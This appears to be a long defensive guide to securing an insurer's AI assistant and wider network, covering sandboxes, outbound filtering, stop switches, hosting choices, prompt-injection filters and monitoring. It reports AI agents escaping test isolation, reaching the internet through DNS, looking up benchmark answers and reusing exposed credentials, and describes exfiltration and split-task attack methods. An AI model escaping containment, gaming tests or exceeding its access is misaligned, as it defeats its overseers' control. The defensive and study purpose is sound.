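An assistant can check an estimate by reading a copy, without being able to alter the original. Read-only access stops a hijacked assistant from deleting claims, changing a bank account or planting instructions for another assistant to read later. It doesn't stop the assistant from leaking what it reads, so the copy should contain only what the task requires.

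Most programs need to save data, and an attacker can exploit that access. NVIDIA warns that someone who can write to certain settings files can make another program run their code, even if the agent has no tool for running commands. It recommends using the operating system to restrict the agent's writing to a workspace where nothing can be run. This protection could fail if the agent can write to even one folder shared with other software.

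### Start afresh for each task

The insurer's software can create a sandbox from a clean, approved copy for each task and destroy it afterwards. This stops malicious code left by an attacker, or one customer's files, from carrying over to the next customer's session. But an instruction planted in the assistant's long-term memory, like the one Varonis planted in Copilot, would survive, because destroying the sandbox doesn't remove anything saved elsewhere.

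Shared services, such as a common store of temporary files, can also connect sandboxes that look separate. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it has removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems.

Starting a fresh sandbox for each short job takes little machine time. If 5,000 of the insurer's 50,000 daily requests need one and each takes two seconds to start, startup uses less than three hours of machine time a day. The insurer can avoid the two-second wait by keeping a few clean sandboxes ready. Long jobs are harder because an agent that works for hours has to save its progress, and the saved notes can carry an attacker's text into the next sandbox.

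### Limit where it can connect

The safest starting point is to block every outbound connection and then list the exceptions. This stops a hijacked assistant from downloading an attacker's tools or sending records directly to an attacker's server. A program that adds up an estimate needs no exceptions. If the assistant also checks for a storm on the date of a claim, it needs access to one weather service.

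The usual weakness is that data can leave through an address on the list, as in EchoLeak. If the list includes a file-sharing site, for example, the attacker can open an account there and have the assistant upload data to it. The attacker can also have the assistant put data in the web address it requests. If an address has room for 1,000 characters and each customer's details take 500, 100 requests can send out the details of 200 customers.

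A list of approved sites is therefore too coarse. For the weather service, the insurer's proxy could accept only a date and a postcode, check that both match the claim, and build the web request itself. A hijacked assistant could then add almost nothing to the request.

The filter also has to cover traffic that is often forgotten, such as DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot through DNS. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes this to an error in OpenAI's DNS setup. OpenAI then blocked the route at two independent layers.

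### Isolation that nobody has tested

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation escaped an environment meant to cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outside attacker had hijacked them. Isolation may fail if a company assumes it works without checking. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside test environments.

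OpenAI isn't the only developer with this problem. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot escaped a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

OpenAI set out its later measures in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A sandbox restricts what each model can use, a virtual machine separates the work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI designed these controls so that breaking one isn't enough to reach the internet.

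OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI's engineers had already strengthened the environment, so these results are a good argument for testing. They are also a reason to keep monitoring, since no test can show that every route is closed.

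An insurer's assistant is a much smaller danger than an unreleased model that may not have finished its safety training. The insurer can start with simple tests. From inside the sandbox, a tester tries to:

- connect to an unlisted website;
- look up an unfamiliar website name;
- find a credential;
- write outside the workspace;
- read a file from another task;
- leave a file that survives the reset.

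Every attempt should fail and trigger an alert. The insurer should repeat these tests automatically after each change to the system, because one altered setting can reopen a route.

### A stop that works

When the OpenAI agent reached the chatbot in September, monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic stop didn't work. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

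A delay like that could be expensive for the insurer. At $480 every ten seconds, the rate in the earlier example, a hijacked assistant with no cap on total payments would pay out about $35,000 in the first 12 minutes and another $432,000 in the next two and a half hours.

OpenAI's *Control Room* says the company's current system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At the same rate of payment, at most four more payments, worth $1,920, could go out in that time. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to notice the problem and decide to intervene, so the insurer would still need its $10,000 daily cap.

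Two features of OpenAI's design are worth copying. The software that runs the models enforces the stop, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build one into their program. Output also stops if Control Room fails. The insurer might want the second feature for payments but not for questions about opening hours, where an unnecessary outage would probably do more harm than running without a working stop switch.

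For the insurer, a full stop could work like this:

1. The tool gateway rejects every new call from the assistant.
2. The payment system holds any payment that hasn't left the bank.
3. The identity system cancels the assistant's credentials.
4. The servers freeze the running sandboxes and keep copies for investigators.
5. The website and the claims inbox direct customers to staff.

None of these steps depends on the model's cooperation. The insurer also needs a switch that stops only payments, because staff may hesitate to shut down a service that handles about 2,100 requests an hour. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Pausing payments first and investigating afterwards makes more sense, since an honest customer loses little if the money arrives an hour late. The insurer should practise both stops on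 a schedule and time them.

Experts doubt that a switch can reliably shut down an advanced model, partly because large models run in data centres around the world that a company may not fully control. A deployer has an easier job because it only has to cut the assistant off from the deployer's tools and customers, even if the model keeps running on the provider's servers.

### Four places to run the model

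Most of these measures apply wherever the model runs, but the choice of host determines who else can access the data and who maintains the model's protections.

| | Provider's public service | Private arrangement in a commercial cloud | Open-weight model on the company's own machines | System with no outside network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Provider processes prompts and may keep them | Cloud company, and sometimes the provider, within the contract's limits | Stays with the company unless the assistant or an intruder sends it out | Stays inside unless a person or device carries it out |
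| Capability | Newest and strongest models | Often the same models, with a smaller choice | Best open-weight models, close to the leaders on some tasks | The same open-weight models, often older, with no live information |
| Cost | Payment by use, with little to set up | Payment by use or for reserved capacity, plus setup | Machines and specialists, even when demand is low | The same, plus a separate network and transfers by hand |
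| Security updates | Provider installs them, often quickly | Provider and cloud company; the customer fixes its own settings | As fast as the company's staff can test and install them | Slowest, because someone has to carry them in |
| Safeguards | Provider supplies refusal training, filters and monitoring | Mostly the provider, but the contract decides who monitors | Developer supplies refusal training; the company supplies the rest | The same, with less outside help during an attack |

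In a cloud contract, "private" may mean that traffic avoids the public internet, that no other customer shares the machines, or that the provider won't keep prompts. A contract can include one of these without the others, so a buyer should ask which ones apply. Unless the service uses a trusted execution environment, the provider's systems still process readable text.

Cutting off the network doesn't prevent prompt injection either. If an employee carries in a document with hidden instructions, the assistant can still follow them and alter records or mislead its user, although it can't send anything directly to the attacker. Isolation also complicates updates. If staff carry them in once a month, a security fix will wait about 15 days on average, and each transfer could bring in malware.

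### What self-hosting gives up

An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself keeps its prompts away from a provider but loses the provider's monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for customers who misuse its released models, and that it can combine evidence from many accounts. If a fraudster emailed the same malicious claim to 50 insurers that used one provider, the provider might notice the pattern. An insurer running its own model would see only the emails it received.

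The company also has to repair its own safeguards, and open-weight models are generally easy to jailbreak. Suppose a fraudster makes ten independent attempts a day, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt works is 9.6% if a provider blocks the method after one day, and 88% if the insurer's own staff take three weeks to hear of the method, build a filter and install it.

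Self-hosting has security advantages. Nobody can remotely withdraw a model that the company has downloaded, whereas customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access when it was withdrawn. The company can also inspect the model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted model normally can't. OpenAI's monitoring of its research starts with detectors that read this internal activity, then passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models.

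### What a developer can do before release

A developer can't fix the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but it can decide before release what the model will learn. To limit misuse, Moonshot left material related to cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and whose parameters it has since published.

Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

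| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Leaving out knowledge has an advantage over refusal training, because removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it what it never learned. But the gain here was small. The released model failed on 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, and still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor. Much of its remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. An attacker can also train a downloaded model further on the missing material.

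If a company hosts such a model and someone hijacks it, the attacker gains a capable hacking tool inside the company's network. The example insurer doesn't need hacking ability to process claims, so it could choose a smaller model or strictly sandbox the large one.

### A worked cost comparison

Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they take up nearly 1,500 gigabytes, so a machine with eight 180-gigabyte chips would have no memory left for processing requests. The insurer would need two such machines.

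Sixteen chips would cost about $561,000 a year at an invented rent of $4 per chip per hour. Monitoring at OpenAI's estimate of 20% would add $112,000, and three specialists at $200,000 each would add $600,000. The total is about $1.27 million a year, compared with $365,000 for a hosted model at two cents a request. Self-hosting would become cheaper at about 174,000 requests a day, or 3.5 times the insurer's current traffic, if the machines could handle the load.

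A model small enough to run on one chip would cost about $35,000 a year in rent. It might be all the insurer needs for a narrow job, such as extracting a policy number and date from an email.

### How to choose

A company without AI security specialists should normally start with a provider's public service, choose a well-defended model and send it as little data as possible. A private cloud arrangement makes sense when a regulator or customer requires control over where data goes or how long anyone keeps it. The company should get that control written into the contract, because a service described as "private" may not include it.

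Self-hosting is reasonable if data cannot legally leave the company, if the company could not tolerate a provider withdrawing a model, or if traffic is high enough to justify the fixed costs. The company also needs staff who can monitor the system and install urgent fixes at any hour. Without such staff, moving the model in-house may make the data less safe.

The insurer can make a different choice for each task. For example, it could send medical reports to a small model on its own machines and use a hosted model for everything else. Ordinary software should sort the documents by type and send any it can't identify to the in-house model.

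Full isolation is worth its cost when a leak would do severe and irreversible damage and the work needs little contact with outsiders. Military designs and research on malware or on models that might try to escape are clear examples. Suppose a defence contractor estimates that a leak would cost $100 million and that isolation would cut the yearly chance of one from 2% to 0.5%. The expected saving is $1.5 million a year, so isolation is worthwhile if it adds less than that to the contractor's annual costs.

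If a leak would cost the insurer $20 million, the same reduction in risk would save it only $300,000 a year. Its assistant also has to read emails from strangers and answer customers, which it couldn't do on a network with no outside connection. The insurer would do better to isolate particular jobs, such as opening attachments and running code, and to keep the rest of the assistant behind narrow tools and a short list of permitted connections.

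## Hardening the rest of the company against AI-equipped attackers

If the example insurer switched off its assistant, attackers could still use AI against it. The insurer's tool gateway, payment caps and sandboxes restrict only its own model. An outsider who has jailbroken a commercial model, or downloaded an open-weight one, chooses that model's instructions and tools. The insurer can't filter that model's output or close the attacker's account, so it can only make its own systems harder to break into.

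A company can become a target without attracting anyone's attention. *The Good Chocolate* (Burton, 2026) reports that a group known as UAT-10147 used AI-assisted tools in a campaign that scanned more than 650,000 internet-facing systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine hacking software written for security testers with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

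### The UK institute's hardest test network

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network without one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it the first time AISI used it.

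*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design of Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows systems form three separate groups, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. The NCSC helped review the design.

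Each model started on an attack machine connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems. Its goal was to take control of the research group by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an intruder can often use in its place.

| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
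| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. At the median price, $10,000 would pay for 59 runs, so the cost of the model would deter few criminals.

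### How far the result applies to live companies

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so a criminal would need a jailbreak or an equally capable model without safeguards to get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wants fuller access.

Security software ran automatically on the network, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly with the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September onwards.

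A router setup error let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is strong evidence that these models can turn a foothold into control of a small, carefully designed network when nobody responds to the attack, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside.

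Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network, at the 95% confidence level, and don't measure the rate on any other network. Most real companies use cloud services, which Zero Energy didn't have. They also have more systems, so an intruder has more ways in but also more to search.

The NCSC warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Companies that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a basic UK security standard, are most at risk. The NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

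Companies may not have long to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI estimate that open-weight models trail the leading models in cyber ability by four to seven months. The NCSC therefore expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability, but a company planning next year's budget should allow for that possibility.

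### Sign-in that resists phishing

The insurer should probably fix sign-in first, because so many documented attacks began with a stolen password or key. The NCSC's advice starts instead with systems exposed to the internet, which another team can often work on at the same time.

The Russian group GTG-20006 automated its phishing, from registering web addresses to watching for victims. A passkey, a cryptographic key usually kept on the user's phone or computer, resists ordinary phishing the way a hardware security key does. The NCSC recommends passkeys wherever possible and a second proof of identity elsewhere, especially for administrators and remote access. The insurer should give the same priority to anyone who can change customers' bank details.

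Passkeys don't stop an attacker from tricking an employee into approving access on the genuine site, which was closer to GTG-20006's main technique. The insurer should therefore restrict which outside applications staff can connect to their accounts. It also needs a strict process for replacing lost passkeys, so that an attacker can't get one by phoning the help desk and posing as an employee.

### Short-lived credentials

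Attackers have automated the search for exposed keys, as GTG-50014 did with 1.8 million Android apps. AI models have also used such keys without a criminal telling them to. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models built by four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) got into real systems while undergoing security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

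The insurer should therefore use short-lived credentials across the whole company, including for databases, cloud accounts and software build systems, and not only for its AI model. The service that issues these credentials needs particularly strong protection, because an attacker who controls it can create new ones, and an outage could stop every program that depends on it.

### Fast patching of exposed systems

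UAT-10147 used language models to write and quickly revise attacks on known flaws in products such as WordPress. Burton says the attacker's broad scanning produced little, but its attacks on specific known flaws were highly effective. Vendors had typically published patches for such flaws, so victims could have prevented the break-ins by installing them in time.

In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. According to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026), the factors that set each deadline include whether the flaw is exposed to the public, whether attackers already exploit it, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them control of the system.

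This approach lets staff fix the urgent flaws quickly because most flaws can wait. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop. If the insurer had 1,000 unfixed flaws in the same proportions, its staff would have to fix 10 within three days and could leave 600 until the next upgrade.

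The NCSC asks for faster patching of internet-facing systems, "within hours (rather than days)". That is a better target for the insurer because an automated attack can easily arrive before the third day. To make it achievable, the insurer should first disconnect anything that doesn't need to face the internet and move many of the remaining systems behind a company sign-in. The NCSC says organisations should plan to remove old internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken into them.

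Hasty updates can also cause damage. A faulty update might take the claims website offline, or an attacker might have tampered with one before it arrived. The insurer can check each update's signature and test it on one server before installing it everywhere. These steps catch many faulty updates, but not malicious code added before the vendor signed the release.

### Division of the network

Once inside a network, attackers use AI to move to other machines. GTG-1002's software tried stolen passwords on one system after another, and AISI's test models combined what they had learned from several systems. Dividing the network limits which other machines each one can connect to. Suppose the insurer has 500 machines. If the network is undivided, an intruder on one laptop can try to attack the other 499. If the insurer splits the machines into ten groups of 50 and blocks connections between groups,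 the intruder can directly reach only the other 49 in that group, plus any services the insurer shares between groups.

The claims database, payment system and backups should each have their own group and administrator accounts. Otherwise, one stolen administrator password would open all of them. Separating them also protects old machines that have no patches. Chichester, an NCSC official, says "We can't patch everything" in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

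Zero Energy's network was also divided, but one wrong router setting let the models get past part of that division. The insurer should therefore test its barriers by trying to connect from each group to the others. Nobody ran AISI's test on an undivided copy of the network, so it is unclear how much the remaining barriers slowed the models down.

### Removal of unused access

Anthropic found that attackers increasingly used Claude to search victims' systems for user accounts. An unused account is especially useful to an intruder because no owner will notice a strange login.

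Suppose the insurer has 300 such accounts, and each has a 0.1% chance of using a password that attackers can find in a leaked list. Attackers' software can try all 300 accounts, and the chance that it gets into at least one is 26%. Deleting the accounts removes that risk and takes little effort. The insurer can disable each account for a month before deleting it, in case an annual report or an overnight program still depends on it. The same review should cover suppliers' remote connections and old permissions on accounts that people still use.

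### Backups that attackers cannot alter

There is less direct evidence that attackers have automated destroying backups. But AISI's models reached administrator control by themselves, and on many networks an administrator can delete the backups with ordinary commands. Burton also notes that the six threats in a 90-day FBI campaign against attackers' use of AI include outages that disable recovery systems.

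At least one backup should be in storage where nobody, not even an administrator, can change it for a fixed period. That period should be longer than an intruder is likely to go unnoticed. If someone corrupts claims records for 21 days before staff notice, backups kept for only 14 days will all contain the damage.

The NCSC also tells organisations to test their backups, since a company may otherwise discover during an attack that it can't restore them. Backups don't help against attackers like GTG-50014, which stole records and demanded money to keep them private.

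### Decoys that reveal intruders

A decoy is a fake account, key, file or server that no employee has any reason to use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. Decoys work well against automated attackers. GTG-50014 tested the credentials it found, and software that tests every key it finds will eventually test a fake one.

Suppose the insurer hides five fake keys among 20 real ones. If an intruder copies all 25 and tests them in random order, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the first five is fake. A careful intruder may recognise some decoys. The insurer's own security scans may also set them off, so staff need a record of where they are. Even so, decoys produce far fewer false alarms than a system that looks for unusual behaviour.

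Some decoys attack the intruder's AI agent. ArtexPot targets Artex, an AI security-testing tool that the NCSC says is currently getting the most attention. Burton describes ArtexPot as a chain of seven decoys that ends with the defender's code running inside the attacking agent's container. A decoy that only raises an alarm gives a company most of the benefit, and most companies shouldn't go further. The attacker may be working from another victim's computer, and running code on it without permission could be illegal.

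### A three-hour time budget

In one attack, the criminal group GTG-50014 went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If someone stole an insurer employee's token at 6 p.m. and the theft triggered an alert immediately, the insurer would have until about 9 p.m. to stop an attack moving at the same pace.

| Response | Time since the theft | How far the attacker has got |
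|---|---|---|
| An employee reviews the alert at 9 a.m. | 15 hours | Has had full control for 12 hours |
| An on-call employee cancels the token | 1 hour | One-third of the way to full control |
| Software cancels the token | 15 minutes | One-twelfth of the way |

The morning review is worse than the table suggests, because an attacker with full control can create new accounts and use them to keep access after the original token is cancelled. Even AISI's slower attacks would leave little time, since a median GPT-6.2 Astra run that began at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:24 the next morning.

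The 15 minutes have to cover everything from collecting the evidence to cancelling the token in every system that accepts it. The insurer might allow five minutes for the alert to arrive, five for software to look for a second suspicious sign, and five for the cancellation. If a decoy raised the alert, the software could skip the second check.

Fifteen minutes is still too slow for some attacks. In Microsoft's internet provider case, the intruder planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes. So automatic cancellation should also end the account's open sessions, revoke any credentials it has created and isolate the machines it has used.

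False alarms do little harm if the software acts only where mistakes are easy to undo. If it wrongly signs out 20 employees a day and each needs three minutes to sign back in, the insurer loses an hour of work a day. Wrongly cancelling the payment system's credential could delay payments to hundreds of customers, so the insurer might send that alert to an on-call employee instead.

The budget also depends on detecting the theft. CISA's testers recently took broad control of the networks at two critical infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. At the other organisation, automatic cancellation would never have started. A token that expires after an hour still gives some protection in that case, unless the attacker uses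 the hour to get another.

### Whether established practice is enough

None of these seven measures is new. Security specialists disagree about whether doing them faster will be enough, or whether AI will find unknown flaws so quickly that only automated defences can keep up.

The NCSC mostly takes the first view. It says that the weaknesses exploited in the recent AI-assisted attacks were not new, and that the attackers' tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blames vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

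Figures from 2025 support this. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* says the catalogue of software flaws grew by more than 40,000 that year, while CISA recorded about 400 as newly exploited. Only about 40 of those 400, or about 10%, were zero-days, flaws that attackers used before a fix was available. A company that installed every fix instantly would still have been exposed to those 40.

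The argument for the second view is that 2025 may be a poor guide to later years. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 17%, although neither solved any in the hardest category. If exploited zero-days rose tenfold to 400 and the number of other exploited flaws stayed at 360, instant patching would miss 53% of exploited flaws instead of 10%.

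Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that the US must speed up "machine-speed" defence. Booz Allen is a government contractor with a commercial interest in that conclusion, but AISI's result lends it some support, since the models AISI tested also did original research to break into the network.

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and so far they seem to be doing so on a larger scale than attackers. Horne said major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and in early November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. But every fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, so a company that installs updates slowly may become less safe.

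Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can move on to another victim if an agent crashes a server, but a company whose defensive agent crashes its own claims system has caused the outage it was trying to prevent. This risk is a good reason not to give an AI agent broad authority to defend the network.

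The first view is the better guide to what a company should do now, because most of the seven measures also help against unknown flaws. Passkeys and a divided network help even if nobody knows which flaw an attacker will use, and a decoy can reveal an intruder who got in through a zero-day. But "faster" now means responding to a stolen token within minutes and an exposed server within hours, which staff can't reliably do by hand at night. The insurer should automate those two responses with ordinary software and fixed rules, and spend money on AI defences only after it has dealt with its unused accounts and exposed systems.

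## Filtering, logging and responding to an attack

A hijacked assistant is harder to notice than an intruder who triggers a decoy, because it searches claims and makes payments with the same tools it uses for its normal work. To catch one, the example insurer has to check the text passing through its assistant, record the assistant's actions, and have staff who can act on what they find.

### Four places for a filter

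A deployer can add its own filters to the provider's at four points.

| Position | What the filter can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The customer's message or claim email | Encoded text, and anything the assistant fetches later |
| On retrieved text | Documents, web pages and tool results, before the model reads them | Instructions that look like ordinary content |
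| On tool calls | The tool, the record and the amount requested | A false claim that led to a permitted call |
| On output | The finished answer, including any links | Payments and changes the tools have already made |

Some of these checks don't need AI. The insurer's software records which claim is open, so it can block any answer that contains another customer's policy number. That rule will rarely block a legitimate answer, although an attacker could get round it by having the assistant encode the number.

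### Choosing a filter for retrieved text

Buyers often choose a filter by its score on a public benchmark, but that score may be a poor guide to how the filter will behave inside their own assistant. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 filters that look for prompt injection in tool results. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks with no attacker present, so every alarm was false. The false alarm rate ranged from zero to over 90%.

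One filter, PIGuard, gave its highest danger score to a message that only confirmed a password change. At its standard setting, it would have stopped 59.8% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL. With its threshold set to wrongly flag only 1% of harmless text, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, an older benchmark, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA.

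Horizon-Labs trained the best filter on text resembling what agents read. It caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections and all of those in a simulated customer service test, at the same 1% rate. These figures are upper bounds because the attacks were fixed in advance. Liu also found that most filters missed instructions to do a harmless, unrelated task.

The insurer should therefore test each candidate on the insurer's own tool results and count the false alarms. Even if a candidate raises none in 1,000 results, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.3%. That would mean 150 false alarms a day if each of the insurer's 50,000 daily requests returned one result.

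Retraining a filter on the latest attack can stop that attack but also make the filter flag legitimate content. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a filter on their own malicious pop-ups. The attack success rate fell from 91.5% to zero on one agent and from 87.0% to zero on another. But when legitimate notices replaced the malicious pop-ups, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7%. The filter had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

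### What a combination of filters achieves

Most published tests examine one defence at a time. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared combinations of defences, starting from 19 jailbreak techniques and 15 defences. They tried the techniques on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and chose five techniques to represent the rest. They then measured how much each set of defences reduced successful attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. To measure lost usefulness, they had another model judge three newer models' answers to ordinary requests, with and without the defences.

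| Combination | Reduction in successful attacks | Change in usefulness | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two input filters, a step that modifies the prompt, and three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |

Usefulness depended more on which filters were used than on how many. The two-filter set reduced usefulness more than the four-filter set because it used WildGuard on the input, which on its own reduced usefulness by 9.6%. PromptGuard, a much smaller filter, reduced it by only 0.8% but stopped fewer attacks.

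In the four-filter set, the input and output filters missed the same attacks nearly twice as often as they would have if their failures had been unrelated. The two input filters let through 17.7% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the two output filters let through 16.3%. If the failures had been unrelated, about 2.9% would have got past both, but the actual figure was 5.4%.

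Luo and Han then tried all three combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Successful attacks fell by 85–100%. The defended models refused between 3 and 20 of 250 harmless requests written to sound dangerous, all of which the undefended models had answered.

These are good results against known jailbreaks, and they justify using more than one filter. They are weaker evidence about how the filters would perform against a skilled attacker, because every attack was a single message and nobody adapted the attacks to the defences. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied by adapting their attacks. The test also used plainly harmful requests, whereas a false theft claim is not plainly harmful.

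### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 10 of the insurer's 50,000 daily requests are attacks, and a filter catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.5% of honest requests.

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9.
- False alerts: 49,990 × 0.005 = about 250.
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 259 = about 3.5%.

The filter correctly passes 99.5% of honest requests, but there are 5,000 times as many honest requests as attacks, so most of its alerts are false. Catching all ten attacks would raise the share of alerts that are real attacks to only 3.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to 26%, so the insurer should ask vendors about false alarms first.

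Reviewing 259 alerts a day at five minutes each would take nearly 22 hours of staff time. Reviewers who find that 96 alerts in 100 are false will probably start dismissing them, much as people click through permission prompts. Staff may also write exceptions to silence the most frequent alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An attacker may later benefit from a forgotten exception.

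If the filter blocked requests instead of raising alerts, it would turn away 250 honest customers a day. A milder response is to switch off the payment tool for any flagged conversation and let the assistant keep answering questions. The assistant normally makes 15 payments a day, so if false alarms fell evenly across all requests, they would delay about one legitimate payment every 13 days.

Stopping an agent requires a stricter threshold than reviewing a single tool call. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor set to flag 5% of tool calls flagged at least one call in 59% of the runs in which the agent had refused to leak data. An insurer that halted its agent at every flag would needlessly stop more than half of such runs.

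### Better evidence from tool calls and account history

The insurer can make its alerts more reliable by looking for a second sign that doesn't depend on wording. One such sign is the tool gateway rejecting a request for another customer's record, which seldom happens in conversations with honest customers. The customer's account provides others, such as a policy that is a week old or a bank account added that morning.

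Suppose a second sign appears with eight of the nine real alerts and 2% of the 250 false ones. Staff could then review the day's 13 urgent alerts, eight of them real, in about an hour. The payment checks and the daily cap would still apply to the ninth attack. Account history should only affect which alerts staff read first, since every honest customer is new at some point and a thief may have taken over an old account.

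The records need to include the details of each call. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that examined only the sequence of an agent's operations. The detector flagged agents that had recalled a deadline from memory and emailed their own team about it, because an agent leaking data performs the same two operations. Only the recipient's address differed, and the detector didn't use addresses.

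### Attacks split into harmless parts

Filters do worst when an attacker divides a task, as the people behind Hephaestus did. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack built to study this problem. One model divided difficult hacking exercises into what looked like ordinary engineering jobs and gave them to agents in separate accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

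Their own monitor connects the conversations:

1. It gives each request a suspicion score.
2. It groups the request with similar ones from other accounts.
3. When a group has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether they form an attack.

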